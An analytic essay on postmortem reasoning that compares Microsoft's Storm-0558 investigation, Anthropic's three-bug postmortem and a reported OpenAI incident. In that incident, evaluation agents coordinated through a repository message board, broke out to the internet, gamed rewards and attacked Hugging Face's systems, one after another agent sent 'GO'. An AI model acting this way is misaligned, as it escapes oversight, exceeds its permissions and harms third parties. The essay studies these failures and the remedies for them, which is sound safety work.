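In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The hackers had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems used to certify a user's identity. They could use it to forge logins for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's checks made the forgeries work for business and government accounts too.

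The State Department noticed the intrusion first, through an alert it had built on a log of mailbox access. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The board was a US government body that brought in industry experts to review major incidents.

Microsoft then had to work out how the hackers had obtained the key. It assigned teams to investigate 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Each team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened again.

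In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) announced that the investigation was over and gave this account:

1. In April 2021 a signing system crashed and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump.
2. The dump should have left out the key, but a timing fault let it in.
3. Staff moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, where scanners failed to spot the key.
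4. The hackers took over the account of an engineer who had access to that network, and stole the key.

Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the MSA key theft itself because it hadn't kept them long enough. It called its explanation of the theft "the most probable mechanism", but presented the earlier steps as findings. The trade press repeated the account, and TechTarget had to add a note to its article *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* when Microsoft corrected the account.

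Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the company had only theorised that such a dump was technically possible. According to the board, Microsoft realised soon after publication that its statements were inaccurate. It admitted the inaccuracies to the board in November but didn't correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions.

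Microsoft also corrected two supporting details. The timing fault affected whether the dump could leave the secure network, not whether it could contain the key. Microsoft had also described moving such dumps as standard practice, but had meant only that no rule prohibited it at the time. Its leading hypothesis was still a vaguer version of its original explanation, in which the key left the secure network through some operational error and the hackers reached it through the engineer's account. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had taken the key.

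### Consistent with the evidence, or supported by it

Nothing Microsoft knew contradicted the crash dump account. But evidence supports an account only if it is more likely when the account is true than when it is false (a likelihood ratio above 1). The logs would have expired however the hackers had used that network to get the key, so their absence doesn't support the crash dump account.

Finding a dump that contained the key would have strongly supported the account. Not finding one counts less against the account if the dump was unlikely to survive until somebody looked. If the search had a 50% chance of finding the dump, assuming there was one, then finding nothing halves the odds that the account is true. If Microsoft routinely deleted dumps that old, finding nothing barely changes those odds.

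Some evidence supported part of the account. The same hackers had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 and accessed documents there, and Microsoft judged that they wanted information about its identity systems. This makes it more likely that the key left through that network, but doesn't favor any particular route through it. Microsoft linked the two intrusions because it knew of no other intrusions by this group, and the board says Microsoft produced no specific evidence of a connection.

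Detail also makes a story more convincing while making it less probable. For the crash dump account to be true, the dump had to contain the key, somebody had to move the dump, the scanners had to miss the key, the stolen account had to have access to the dump, and the hackers had to find the key in it. If each of these had an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all five was about 33%.

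The company in the database example could easily make the same mistake. It might write that the agent opened a settings file at step 12, saw "db-main" listed under test servers, and later deleted what it took for a test database. The tool log would fit this account, but it would fit equally well if the file had contained an instruction to remove old databases.

### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic had better evidence for *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025. Users had complained for weeks that Claude's answers had got worse, and the company traced the problem to three overlapping bugs:

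- **Wrong servers.** Some requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic.
- **Corrupted output.** A faulty setting on one type of chip sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
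- **Dropped tokens.** A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

The third bug is an example of how engineers can misidentify a root cause. They had seen tokens disappear in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, but it had been hiding a deeper bug.

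Anthropic's own tests didn't pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also affected different platforms at different rates, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, and this kept engineers from seeing the failures they needed to reproduce. An investigator of an agent may have the same problem if the transcript survives but contains customers' data that the investigator isn't allowed to read.

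Once the engineers had found the bugs, they could trace each one to a specific software change and reverse or repair it. Microsoft could not do this for the theft. Anthropic didn't have to ask why Claude "chose" a Thai character, because the fault was in the software that ran the model. A postmortem of a deletion can be equally conclusive if a similar bug produced the command, but not if the model was working normally.

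### What OpenAI's report explains

OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026. The report is strongest on how the agents got access, identifying the flaws they used and giving the time of many steps to the minute. The trouble started during training, well before July. By 26 May, agents were leaving each other notes in Artifactory, the internal software repository, and using a flaw in it to reach the internet.

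OpenAI also lists warnings that it didn't act on:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the repository, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, and the hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response weren't aware of the message board or its significance.

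Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the first two as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's report acknowledges that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, says "should have".

The post is more candid, but neither version meets Allspaw's standard for an explanation. To understand the decision on 27 June, a reader would need to know what the on-call staff saw, how often harmless evaluations set off similar alerts, and what OpenAI would have lost by stopping the run. OpenAI provides none of this information, though it says it is still reviewing how it responded.

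The report's account of training is more informative. One agent had to re-create software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it, and received a reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't set one. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time that way. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack.

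A behaviour that earns rewards and becomes more common has probably been reinforced. But OpenAI doesn't report training a model without those rewards to see whether the behaviour disappears, and its post says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the agents did later.

Impossible tasks may also have contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Agents could have turned to the board out of frustration with an impossible task. They could also have had more time to come across it, because an agent stops working once it solves its task. OpenAI did find that agents allowed to reason for longer used the board more.

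OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Cook would expect a confluence in any serious accident, but "rare" is harder to justify. Three conditions that each occur one time in ten coincide one time in a thousand if they are independent. Here, impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for help, which led them to the board. If one condition tends to bring about the next, the combination may not be rare.

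OpenAI's two documents explain the agents' behavior differently. According to the report, the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". According to the post, most of them already had the correct flag and were worried about the grader. The post's account is closer to what Wijk and colleagues found, and it is better supported, since the post quotes a good deal of the agents' reasoning and the report hardly any.

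Neither document includes the prompt. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits it and says OpenAI didn't respond to a question about it. Without the prompt, readers can't check what the agents were told about the task's limits.

### When the right fix depends on the reason

A postmortem exists mainly to prevent a repeat, and some fixes work even when the cause is unknown. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in late June 2023, which ended the hackers' access although nobody knew how they had obtained the key. But the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the hackers might have taken other keys or sensitive data, which cancelling one key did not address. To prevent another theft, Microsoft would have to know how the first one happened or close every plausible route.

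The hackers also kept trying, and Microsoft saw them switch to phishing almost immediately. Something similar happened at OpenAI after the repository crashed. Responders blocked the route that the agents had used to gain administrator rights, removed the shared password from new runs, and had a rebuilt repository online early on 6 July. Less than two days later, agents were on the internet again. The repair would have been enough for an ordinary bug, which doesn't look for another way in, but these agents still had impossible tasks and good reason to keep looking.

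OpenAI has since tested a broader remedy. It built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and reports that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products. OpenAI refers to ChatGPT's harness in one place and Codex's in another, and doesn't give the number of runs. This is an edit experiment, and such a large drop is encouraging. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the harness together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether the agents had been unsure of their limits or had ignored them, because clearer limits could restrain agents in either case.

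Monitoring depends less on the agents' motives. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That seems plausible because these agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but it might not hold for a model that writes less. An alert also has to lead to action, and the one on 27 June didn't. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false, which addresses that failure directly.

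Retraining depends much more on why the agent acted. OpenAI's post describes an agent that paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, writing that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote that authorisation had arrived and went ahead.

OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should help if the agent believed that another agent could give it permission. If it was looking for an excuse, the training may only remove that one. OpenAI could investigate by replaying the agent repeatedly from the pause, sometimes with no reply and sometimes with a "STOP" reply. If it went ahead about as often without the "GO", the message probably wasn't why it acted. Neither document mentions such a test.

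The company in the database example can sort its own remedies in the same way:

| Remedy | If the agent mistook the server | If it obeyed a stray instruction | If it knew and went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep backups that the agent can't reach | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Take away its access to production | Prevents a repeat | Prevents a repeat | Prevents a repeat unless it finds another way in |
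| Give the database a clearer name | Helps | May help | Doesn't help |
| Train it to ignore instructions in files | Doesn't help | Helps | Doesn't help |
| Train it to respect restrictions | Helps little | Helps little | Helps if the training works |

The company can justify the first two on the day of the incident, and a postmortem that recommended only those would be enough to protect this database. It would be much less useful to a manager who wants to give the same agent access to payroll. Clear labels may be enough to make an agent that confuses servers safe there, but they aren't enough for one that knowingly ignores restrictions.
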